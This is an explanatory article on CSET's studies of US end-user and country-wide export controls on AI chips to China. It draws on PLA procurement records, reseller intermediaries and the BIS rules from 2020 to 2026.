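# CSET's research on end-user and country-wide export controls for AI chips

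## How the United States controlled chip sales to China, and CSET's first studies (2020–2021)

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. The United States applies them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Computer chips are dual-use, including AI chips, the processors suited to training or running artificial intelligence models. The best-known AI chips are high-end graphics processing units (GPUs). Since 2018 the US government has tightened its controls on chip sales to China, in part to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Officials and analysts disagree about whether to restrict particular Chinese buyers or every buyer in China.

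The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has worked on that question since 2020. Its reports present their authors' views. Its best-known finding, from 2022, is that restrictions on particular buyers are probably insufficient. In 2020 and 2021, however, its researchers recommended roughly that kind of restriction for chips.

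### How BIS draws a control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the dual-use controls. Its main instrument is the licence requirement, which makes exporters apply to BIS and wait for an answer before shipping. BIS can approve these applications, but their chances depend heavily on whether it reviews them "case by case" or under a "presumption of denial". In *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, the CSET researcher Saif Khan (2020) found that officers had historically approved most of the case-by-case applications for chip technology. An approval for China took four to five weeks on average between 2014 and 2018, and nearly seven in 2019.

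BIS can require a licence based on the item, the destination country, the end user (whoever receives the item) or the end use (what the item is for). The Commerce Control List combines the first two. Each entry describes a technology, often with a technical threshold such as a level of performance, and BIS specifies which countries it can't be exported to without a licence. When China is one of them, the control is country-wide, meaning it covers every Chinese buyer, public or private.

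End-user and end-use controls apply in addition to the list. They cover more items, and applications under them are usually refused. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper published with the Brookings Institution, give an example of each. A ban on selling chips to the Chinese military is an end-user control, while a ban on selling them to any Chinese organisation that would put them in weapons is an end-use control.

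The main end-user control is the Entity List. According to BIS's *Entity List* guidance, the agency first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since grown to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. If an entry covers "all items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rulebook), the exporter needs a licence even for goods that could otherwise go to China without one. By Khan's count, the list held roughly 180 Chinese entities in October 2020.

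The list identifies organisations by name, so a subsidiary under another name can fall outside it. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, with an ownership threshold of 50 per cent. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

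BIS's military end-user rule, *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, requires an exporter to get a licence for certain items if it has "knowledge" that they are intended, even in part, for a military use or a military user in China. The definition of a military user includes the armed services, the national police, most intelligence bodies and any organisation whose functions are meant to support military end uses. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule began in 2007 as a control on end uses alone, and BIS widened it in April 2020 to cover military users in China.

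Exporters then had to work out who counted as a military end user. BIS published a Military End-User List in December 2020 to help them, but the list is not exhaustive, and exporters remain responsible for judging everyone who is not on it. That judgement is hard because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernisation. US agencies have struggled with it too. The Wisconsin Project compared three other American lists of Chinese military companies with similar criteria in *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment*, and found that only 20 of the 86 companies on them appeared on all three.

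### One sale under each rule

Suppose that in October 2020 a distributor in California has a hundred server GPUs to sell. An online retailer in Hangzhou wants them. The distributor needs no licence, because the Commerce Control List did not cover GPUs for China at that time. (It did cover field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase. A crate of those would have needed a licence for any Chinese buyer.)

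If the buyer is instead Sugon, a supercomputer developer that BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, the distributor needs a licence for anything it sells to the company, and BIS will presumably refuse.

If the buyer is a PLA research institute that appears on no list, the distributor knows that it is selling to the military. But the military end-user rule applies only to specified items, and Khan concluded that these "probably" did not include GPUs. The wording of the relevant entry arguably covered them, but the chip designer AMD classified its GPUs as EAR99, the category for dual-use goods that are not on the control list. On AMD's reading, the distributor could ship to the institute without a licence. It could also ship to a private company that plans to use the GPUs in producing tanks, since the end-use half of the rule relies on the same list of items. So in late 2020 the type of chip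 most associated with AI was subject to less control than several others.

Finally, suppose the buyer is a reseller in Shenzhen who does not mention a customer. The distributor has no knowledge of a military user, so it ships the GPUs. If the reseller passes them on to Sugon, that transfer inside China also requires a US licence, but the reseller must apply for it, and it is a Chinese company that American investigators cannot easily inspect.

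A country-wide control on GPUs, like the one BIS introduced in October 2022, would require a licence for all of these sales. The distributor would need to know the destination and the chip's specifications, but not the buyer's business.

### Chips made outside the United States

The example is unrealistic in placing the warehouse in California, because Nvidia and AMD design GPUs but pay foreign factories to make them. In 2020, only Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung manufactured chips at 5 nanometres (nm), then the most advanced process. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai is not exported from the United States, so the US government can control it only on one of two special legal grounds.

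Under the *de minimis* rule, US controls apply to a foreign-made item if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. For shipments to China, Khan gives the threshold as zero for most controlled chips and 25 per cent for controlled memory chips and for uncontrolled chips. American design work does not count towards the share once it is part of a physical chip, which is a large omission when design is what the American company contributes. If AMD sends a processor design to Taiwan for manufacture, the rule does not cover the finished chips when they are shipped to China, even if the design is entirely American.

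The foreign-produced direct product rule applies to a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain controlled American technology, software or equipment to make it. This is potentially the much stronger of the two rules, because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American machines.

BIS put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but a listing by itself did not widen either rule on foreign-made goods. Huawei could still buy from TSMC, and some American chip companies supplied it from factories abroad. BIS responded in May 2020 with a direct product rule covering chips Huawei designed, and in August it extended the rule to any chip made with US equipment. TSMC complied. Khan later judged the approach effective, reasoning that no advanced factory could operate without American equipment for the foreseeable future.

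Even then, the restriction depended on which companies BIS listed. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, and the company was able to resume technology licensing and partnerships with American and other foreign firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### Withhold the machines, sell most of the chips

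CSET based its early recommendations on China's dependence on imports. Khan and Flynn estimated that Chinese companies owned 15.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity. That figure is measured in wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, so a wafer of decade-old chips counts as much as a wafer of new ones. When they counted transistors instead, China's share fell to 3 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States together. China's share was 1.1 per cent for processes of 16 nm and below.

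These numbers are rough because they include planned production lines and assume that each site runs entirely on its most advanced process. Khan and Flynn thought China's real position was probably weaker, since much of the 14 nm capacity at SMIC, its leading chipmaker, was "aspirational". Sales figures also suggest a weak position. In 2018, Chinese chip companies earned $24 billion, equal to about 15 per cent of the $155 billion worth of chips the country consumed, although the consumption figure includes chips later exported inside finished devices.

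China depended even more on other countries for the machines that make chips. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 per cent of that market and China about 2 per cent. Khan and Flynn therefore wanted the three governments to stop granting licences for the key equipment, above all the photolithography tools that print circuit patterns at 45 nm and below. They projected that China's share of world capacity would drop to 10.6 per cent, and its transistor-weighted share to 0.2 per cent, as the machines it already owned wore out. The projection assumes that Chinese companies could not maintain the machines adequately without foreign help.

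For chips, they advised the allies to do nearly the opposite and keep selling to China for peaceful commercial purposes, refusing only the military and the state's surveillance apparatus. They worried about import substitution, in which Chinese customers cut off from foreign chips would buy from Chinese factories and so help build the industry that the equipment controls were meant to hold back. They added in a footnote that controls on chips might be inadvisable until the equipment controls had succeeded.

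Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, proposed controls in two steps. First, the allies should control advanced chipmaking equipment and materials, with a presumption of denial whenever the buyer is a Chinese chip factory. He insisted on the presumption because case-by-case review usually ended in approval and so had little effect. If these controls kept China reliant on imports, the allies could then refuse advanced chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing organisations, human-rights violators and anyone collaborating with the military, while everyone else in China could keep buying them.

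Khan opposed broader controls on chips largely for economic reasons. Nvidia earned 24 per cent of its revenue in China and AMD 26 per cent, and he warned that broad controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. A loss of equipment sales would be temporary by comparison, because the world would need the same number of chips and manufacturers outside China would buy the machines to make them. He also noted that the US Defense Department used less than 1 per cent of the world's chips and that the Chinese military was unlikely to use much more. If so, a control aimed at the PLA would affect very little trade, but it could be hard to enforce, because a buyer that needs so few chips can get them through small orders.

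He did treat AI chips somewhat differently. He proposed that exporters of leading-edge server chips report the buyers, types and quantities, including for resales inside China, and that any buyer found using the chips dangerously or for military purposes then face controls. He also pointed out that a Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent cloud computing time on chips it was not allowed to import, without any export taking place. BIS did not adopt a control on remote access until November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

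CSET's other work from the period also treated machines and chips differently. *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommends barring exports of advanced equipment and placing "targeted" controls on chips. All of this advice depended on telling dangerous buyers from harmless ones, and listing buyers had mixed results in the cases Khan had collected in 2020. When BIS listed the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, engineers from an American equipment supplier left Jinhua's new $6 billion plant the same day, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. But BIS's 2015 listing of several of China's National Supercomputing Centers, which cut them off from Intel's processors, "backfired". The centers turned to Chinese-designed chips, and their TaihuLight machine was the most powerful supercomputer in the world from 2016 to 2018.

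Both cases are quite different from a PLA laboratory ordering a few dozen GPUs. Fujian Jinhua needed room-sized machines that the manufacturer's own staff usually install, and Khan knew of no precedent for diverting such equipment in China. GPUs are small enough for a reseller to mail. The 2020 and 2021 papers left open whether a control on named users kept such chips from the Chinese military in practice.

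## What PLA purchase records showed about end-user controls (2021–2022)

The Chinese military advertises much of its routine purchasing. CSET researchers gathered 66,207 purchasing notices from the PLA and China's state-owned defence companies, dated 30 March to 1 December 2020, and used them for two reports on what the PLA buys and who supplies it. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined AI equipment of all kinds. *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), again with Fedasiuk as lead author, examined AI chips and found that end-user controls are probably insufficient.

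### Who sells AI to the PLA

Some of the notices were requests for proposals, which show only that a buyer wanted something. Award notices are better evidence because they record the winning supplier, though they don't show that the goods arrived. Fedasiuk and colleagues had 21,086 award notices, of which 18,354 were public and the rest confidential or secret. The PLA's service branches issued only 3,726 of the public ones. Most of the others came from state-owned defence companies, so a "PLA contract" in this research is often an order from a company such as the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes spacecraft and missiles.

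To find the AI purchases, the researchers searched the titles of the public awards for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They got 523 results and removed 180 that had little to do with AI. The word "learning", for instance, also matched contracts for military education. The remaining 343 were 1.9 per cent of all public awards. They were mostly small, with an average value of $240,000 where the notice gave a price. The researchers thought the PLA's largest programmes were probably classified.

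These contracts went to 273 suppliers, most of which won only one. Private companies accounted for 166 of the suppliers. Two-thirds of those companies had opened since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees.

The researchers then looked for the 273 names on three US government lists: the Entity List, a Treasury Department list that restricts investment, and a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List restricts what American firms can sell to a company. The researchers found 22 of the names, or 8 per cent, on at least one list. In *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, an opinion article accompanying the report, Fedasiuk wrote that "less than 8 percent" were on the Entity List. The two figures are compatible because the 22 include any companies that were only on the other two lists.

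Some of the unlisted suppliers belonged to listed groups. Depending on the list, between 83.5 and 91.2 per cent of suppliers were not listed and had no listed parent. BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would extend controls to some of the unlisted suppliers.

The 8 per cent figure is the share of suppliers the lists covered, not the share of American technology that reached the PLA, since many of the 273 suppliers may have sold it nothing American. CSET noted in its summary that some made a business of reselling foreign goods. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was on none of the lists, won a contract in August 2020 to supply CASC with sensor equipment. A Chinese business directory describes the company as mainly a distributor of American and Japanese instruments.

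### Ninety-seven chips

While working on *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues noticed that PLA units and defence companies were buying Nvidia and Xilinx processors through intermediaries, although computing hardware was not the paper's original subject. One supplier to the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then the branch responsible for space and cyber operations, had registered the web address "nvidiagpu.com".

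*Silicon Twist* searched the same collection for AI chips, counting high-end GPUs, field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) and application-specific chips useful for training AI systems, and found 24 public contracts for a total of 97 chips. Nearly all the chips were designed by four American companies (Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi) and made in Taiwan and South Korea. CSET found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei's HiSilicon, Sugon or Hygon.

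In every case the contract went to a Chinese intermediary. The seven companies were in Beijing, Tianjin, Zhengzhou, Hangzhou and Xi'an, according to The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022), a detailed account of the report from a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government.

Ninety-seven chips in 24 contracts is about four chips per contract, which suggests laboratories equipping a few workstations. The PLA's total stock can hardly be estimated from these records, because they cover only eight months of one year and leave out anything the military bought in secret. The balance between American and Chinese chips could be different in those secret purchases. CSET's one-page summary of the report said the cases "prove" that the Chinese military uses intermediaries to get US-designed chips. That is slightly too strong, because the records end when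 a contract is awarded, before any chips are delivered. They are good evidence that PLA buyers wanted American chips and could find resellers willing to promise them.

### Why the sales probably needed no licence

CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other government. None of the seven suppliers was named on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. Most of the orders were for GPUs, which did not need a licence for export to China at the time. The military end-user rule did not apply to chips shipped from factories outside the United States, even when an American company had designed them. CSET found that other governments had no specific controls on chip exports to China, except for some types of FPGA covered by multilateral agreements.

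That exception is the weakest point in the conclusion. Khan had found that the US control list covered FPGA exports to China, and at least one of the 24 contracts included FPGAs. CSET's "likely" therefore has to include the possibility that a few of the chips needed a licence.

If CSET was right, the resellers had no control to evade, so the purchase records only show how the PLA bought chips when almost nothing restricted the sale. They can't show how the PLA would have coped with an end-user control that covered GPUs, applied to chips from Taiwan and named the main suppliers, because no such control existed in 2020. There was also no country-wide control on GPUs for comparison, since BIS's interim final rule (2022) came out four months after the report. The claim that end-user controls are "likely insufficient" is therefore a prediction based on CSET's reasoning about what buyers and sellers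 would do next.

### What more listings could and could not repair

BIS could have fixed several of these gaps while keeping end-user controls. It could have listed the seven suppliers. It could have extended the military end-user rule to otherwise uncontrolled chips, an option that FedScoop, a government technology news site, mentioned in its report on the study. Because listing alone would have left gaps, BIS could also have backed the listings with a direct product rule, as it had done for Huawei. The Wire China, a business magazine, explained in July 2026 that sellers in China can still legally supply listed universities with some foreign-made Nvidia products that fall below the technical thresholds.

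CSET argued that even wider end-user controls would fall short, partly because one reseller can easily replace another, and compared a crackdown on intermediaries to "whack-a-mole". One of the seven intermediaries, Beijing Hengsheng Technology, won a contract in August 2020 to supply a CASC subsidiary with Nvidia TX1 processors and Xilinx Virtex-7 FPGAs. The Epoch Times reported that the two contact email addresses in Hengsheng's public financial records also belonged to dozens of other technology consultancies in Beijing. If BIS had listed Hengsheng, whoever ran those companies could presumably have bid under another name.

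BIS would have been slow to respond. In his opinion article, Fedasiuk wrote that each listing takes months of planning and must then pass a review by several agencies. A misspelled name can make the listing ineffective, and a listed company can change its name. Seven officers reviewed all the applications to sell to listed organisations, while tens of thousands of Chinese companies had permission to supply the PLA.

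The chips are also hard to track once they leave the factory. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) quotes the CSET researchers as saying that the chips "do not carry an easily observable signature" in transit. A manufacturer can check the distributor it sells to but may know nothing about the distributor's customers, and a longer list does not help if it never learns the final buyer's name. CSET accepted that American chip companies might not know that some of their products were going to the Chinese military.

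Even perfect tracking would not fully solve the problem, because the PLA often doesn't need to buy the chips itself. It buys finished AI systems from private companies and universities, which buy American chips for their own work. In November 2020, for example, a unit of the Strategic Support Force ordered a system for processing multilingual text from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. That company's products run on Nvidia processors, including the Tesla P40 GPU, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues. A developer could also train a model on GPUs in its own offices and deliver only the software, so no chip would reach the military.

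These arguments are not equally strong. How easily the PLA can replace a supplier varies, since a new reseller may charge more, take longer or fail to deliver, and neither report measured how quickly new suppliers appeared after a listing. The shortage of staff is a funding problem, and Fedasiuk himself told FedScoop that "this is a resource problem". The purchase of finished systems is much harder to deal with, because to stop it BIS would have to list every company and university that sells AI to the PLA, including many with mostly civilian customers. The list would cover so much of China's AI industry that it would start to resemble a country-wide control. The evidence for this argument comes mainly from the 273 suppliers in the earlier report, since the 97 chips were all direct purchases of hardware.

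### Sitonholy, from contract to listing

One of the suppliers in *Silicon Twist* was later added to the Entity List. According to The Epoch Times, the CSET researchers named Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that won a contract in April 2020 to supply Nvidia Titan V GPUs to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Sitonholy advertised itself as an "elite-level" Nvidia partner and an authorised distributor, and its customers included 80 per cent of the Chinese universities working on AI, so it was not a shell company.

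Sitonholy won another military contract in 2022, worth about $117,000, to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong province. The Wire China, which reported the award in June 2026, could not establish whether Sitonholy delivered the accelerators.

BIS put Sitonholy on the Entity List on 11 April 2024. It said in *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024) that the company had acquired and tried to acquire "U.S.-origin items" in support of China's military modernisation. The listing requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. At a Senate hearing the day before, the Commerce Department official Kevin Kurland described the firms in the case as "involved with providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs", according to The Japan Times (2024). The same rule listed Beijing Anwise, a maker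 of testing and weapons-evaluation software that Fedasiuk and colleagues had profiled in 2021.

The listing came four years after Sitonholy's first known contract, which appeared in public military records, and about 22 months after CSET named the company in a widely reported study. The delay supports Fedasiuk's complaint about slow listings and his case for more analysts who read Chinese.

The notice gives no date for the start of BIS's inquiry, so it does not show how long BIS needed to act. BIS also did not mention CSET or the 2020 contract, so the listing may have been based on other evidence.

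The case also counts somewhat against the whack-a-mole argument. Sitonholy was one of the largest channels for Nvidia processors in China, and the listing "effectively ended" its Nvidia distributorship, according to industry sources in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2024). A company of that size is harder to replace than a consultancy that exists only as an email address. But by April 2024 the country-wide controls already covered Nvidia's most powerful chips, so Sitonholy mainly lost the right to sell the weaker models that Nvidia still offered in China. It was also selling Huawei's AI chips by then. It is unknown whether the PLA found it any harder to get GPUs afterwards, and Nvidia still listed more than 120 other partners in China in 2026.

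### Why CSET rejected an embargo, and what it proposed

CSET considered a full embargo on AI chip sales to China as an alternative to restricting named buyers, but advised against it, mostly for economic reasons. China accounted for about 25 per cent of the world's consumption of AI chips, and CSET estimated those sales at between $2.5 billion and $5 billion in 2021. AMD, Nvidia and Intel each earned between 25 and 27 per cent of their revenue there, according to a trade-press summary, NicolasR's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report*. CSET warned that a sudden embargo could have "severe and potentially catastrophic consequences" for the American chip industry and for long-term innovation.

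The revenue figures overstate the danger because they cover everything the three companies sold in China, including ordinary processors for personal computers, and an embargo on AI chips would have affected only part of that. The estimate of $2.5 billion to $5 billion is a better guide to the direct loss, though it is still a large sum. American subsidies for new chip factories might give companies some alternative to the Chinese market, but CSET was unsure "whether, or how" the government could compensate them for losing it.

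The embargo would also have needed the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, where the factories are. CSET thought that persuading their governments would be "extremely difficult" and that trying would alienate them.

Khan and Flynn had warned that cutting off foreign chips would help China's own chip industry, and *Harnessed Lightning*, which Fedasiuk co-wrote, repeated the warning. But when FedScoop asked him in July 2022 whether tighter controls would speed up China's efforts, he was sceptical, because China was already spending so heavily on its chip industry that he could not imagine what a bigger push would look like.

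CSET recommended controlling chips based on their physical and technical features. It proposed that the Commerce Department work with industry to identify the types most useful for military AI and add them to a list of "emerging and foundational technologies", which Congress had ordered in 2018 but the department had still not published. The United States would then persuade its partners, above all Taiwan and South Korea, to control the same chips. CSET also wanted the government to hire more analysts to study Chinese-language sources such as the purchase records.

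A technical threshold would deal with several of the problems in the 2020 data. It would apply even if the buyer was a newly registered consultancy. If Taiwan and South Korea adopted the same threshold, it would no longer matter that the chip had never been in the United States. Unlike an embargo, a licence requirement would let governments approve sales they considered harmless.

Before approving those sales, though, officials would still have to judge the buyers. CSET suggested that the Commerce Department "coordinate with partners to screen intended end-users" before export, but this screening would involve much the same difficulties as before. Officials would have to decide whether a distributor in Tianjin would resell its GPUs to a military academy, or whether a software company in Nanjing would use them to build something for the PLA. Many of the same chips would probably still reach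 the military if officials approved most applications, while refusing most of them would come close to the embargo that CSET had rejected, with similar costs to the industry.

CSET called the question of how to manage the PLA's access to chips, or whether to try at all, contentious, with "too many unknown variables to answer confidently". Fedasiuk was more optimistic in his interview, where he said he expected controls of this kind to have a "substantial impact". He thought that South Korea would cooperate and that Taiwan's leaders "would probably jump at" the idea. CSET expected both governments to resist an embargo, so their support would probably have depended on how many sales the new system allowed.

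## Evidence gathered under country-wide controls (October 2022–2026)

In October 2022 BIS imposed a country-wide control on advanced AI chips, and researchers could begin to look at how the PLA's buyers responded.

### A limit on the chip, a licence for the country

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export chips above a technical threshold to any buyer in China. The threshold covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory, and that also reached a set level of processing power. Transfer speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips that constantly pass data to each other. Nvidia's A100 and H100 were above the threshold. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the control applied only to China, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, apart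 from a narrow exception for American-headquartered companies.

*Silicon Twist* had also proposed a threshold, but it relied on screening buyers and on cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea. BIS instead planned to refuse nearly every buyer, and it applied American law to chips made abroad without waiting for the two governments. For chips above the threshold, the result was close to the embargo that CSET had rejected.

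Companies could keep selling chips below the threshold. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this as deliberate. It lists protecting American companies' revenue, CSET's main concern about an embargo, as one of the controls' three aims.

A published threshold also lets chip designers build chips that stay below it. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* notes that BIS dropped the exchange-rate condition in October 2023 and brought both models under control. By then Nvidia had been free to sell the A800 in China for about a year. It then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

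The 2023 revision also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese company could not avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. This coverage became uncertain after the Trump administration withdrew a set of global chip restrictions. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the withdrawal let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips legally. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports his argument and the administration's guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that these sales need a licence. So outside China, even the country-wide control depends on sellers knowing who owns the buyer.

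BIS has also kept end-user and end-use controls for less advanced goods. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed. Selling memory with a bandwidth density above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to any buyer in China requires a licence. Suppliers can sell older types there, but only directly to the final user, and only if that user will not use them for AI. The ban on distributors addresses the PLA's reliance on intermediaries.

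End-use controls rely on the customer being honest. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC had used shell companies to get around the 2022 end-use controls on chipmaking equipment, which were legally the strictest controls in the package.

### A longer list of suppliers

CSET's next study of award notices covered 2023 and 2024. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts, mostly from the PLA itself. They sorted the notices with keywords and a language model, and a researcher decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The contracts had 1,560 different winners. The difference between this figure and the 273 suppliers in *Harnessed Lightning* does not measure growth, because the new study covered a longer period and used a much broader search.

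The researchers looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were what CSET calls nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds had opened since 2010, and most were small. McFaul and colleagues found that the "vast majority" of the vendors and research institutions faced no US sanctions. They give no count, so the result is not directly comparable with the 8 per cent of suppliers that CSET found on US lists in the 2020 data.

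The researchers classify vendors as "nontraditional" based on what the companies disclose about themselves, and they think many of these vendors "almost certainly" have indirect or hidden state ties. One nontraditional vendor, Sichuan Tengden, sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it.

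The older defence organisations also remain the largest suppliers. Eleven of the top 15 contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and 25 organisations won 23 per cent of all contracts. State-owned companies earned $242.9 million, almost half the value of all contracts with a published price, while nontraditional vendors earned $100.8 million. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor.

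These figures are somewhat encouraging for end-user controls. BIS could cover much of the money by listing a few dozen state groups and military universities, and it has already listed some of their institutes. Small suppliers are harder to cover, because more than 1,200 of the winners appear only once in the data and CSET did not classify them.

BIS's affiliates rule, which is still suspended, would mainly help with the state groups, because it would cover the subsidiaries of listed research institutes. It would do less about nontraditional vendors, most of which probably have no listed parent.

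The rule could even miss the most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts. It is a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which BIS listed in 2019. According to McFaul and colleagues, iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021 to owners whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. If the executives hold the shares themselves and are not on the list, the ownership test would not apply.

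These findings do not measure the PLA's access to chips, because the contracts cover many kinds of AI goods and services, including drones, translation software and virtual-reality training, and some of the winners may use no American hardware. The study is better evidence of how many organisations BIS would need to identify. The researchers recommended more detailed assessments of individual Chinese organisations and warned that blanket restrictions on research partnerships could harm American science. They did not use the study to argue for country-wide controls.

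### What the PLA asked for

Two of the three researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, took a firmer position in April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss a package of export control bills. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, argued that American chips help the PLA, which seeks the chips themselves and also uses AI models that Chinese companies trained on them.

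Their evidence comes from requests for proposals, which show demand but not purchases. *China's Military AI Wish List*, an earlier CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), explains how CSET collects and sorts these documents. That study used more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, but largely set aside those about semiconductors for later work. CSET withholds references to the individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check its reading of them.

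The PLA most commonly sought American computing power through requests to buy chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, using language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sixteen H100s, which would fill two standard servers, could run models of the size the laboratory named but are far too few to train a leading one. In July 2025 another request specified a server with H20s for a simulated "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick thought could be useful for modelling weapons.

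Some units wanted to rent computing power. A July 2024 request sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100s or A100s. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 could apply to a supplier that rents out such chips from a data centre abroad. The rule would probably make little difference if the chips were already in China, because the supplier could fill the order without exporting anything.

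McFaul and Bresnick reason that if export controls slow down China's commercial laboratories, the PLA will get weaker models, whether or not it obtains any chips itself. They found requests to use DeepSeek's models for translation, flight path analysis, cyberattack training and the command of groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained those models on American-designed chips. Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China found that more than 90 per cent of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 relied on Western hardware for training.

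The PLA's use of open Chinese models is a much better argument for country-wide controls than the direct purchases are. A developer can have no military customers and still publish a model that a PLA unit downloads, so there may be no military end user for BIS to list. But the argument is incomplete because the PLA can also download open models from other countries, including the United States. Without the Chinese models, it would lose only the difference between the best Chinese model and the best alternative, which McFaul and Bresnick do not estimate.

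CSET's researchers acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. They mention "hundreds" of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but many of the procurement documents also require domestic technology. CSET promised a fuller study of the PLA's requests for computing resources, but it had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

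### Failed tenders and unconfirmed deliveries

The corporate-data company WireScreen assembled a longer series of records, which lets researchers look for changes after each new control. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a particular chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

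These totals include records from before the chips came under control, so they are not counts of violations. They also mix requests with awards. The title of WireScreen's announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is stronger than the records support. The New York Times reported that suppliers agreed in some cases to deliver the chips, but that the records do not document the final delivery. Costello nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records are strong evidence of persistent demand and of suppliers willing to promise the chips, and CSET's 2020 records showed about as much.

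WireScreen's more original evidence is of failed tenders and shortages of suppliers after the controls took effect. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's Cyberspace Force, could not complete some purchases of American technology and had to readvertise them in another form. Other military buyers lowered their technical requirements. Costello estimated that the PLA took about a year to adapt.

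The Jiangnan case allows a rare comparison of end-user and country-wide controls. BIS put the institute on the Entity List in 2019, but Costello noticed its difficulties increase after the country-wide controls of 2022 and 2023. This would be expected if resellers could still buy A100s freely before October 2022 and pass them on. However, this is only one institute, and the increase could also have other explanations. Nvidia's best chips were scarce everywhere in 2023, and Chinese policy was pushing military buyers towards domestic products.

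Buyers and suppliers also changed their methods. Costello counted 374 companies in the supply network, from large listed distributors to firms with a single employee. One switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day. Military units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the orders looked like domestic purchases. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a $354,000 contract for building work, according to The Wire China. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a deal worth about $2.8 million to rent GPU time from Paratera, a commercial provider. The chips stay in a data centre inside China and the military sends its work to them, so there is no shipment for customs to intercept.

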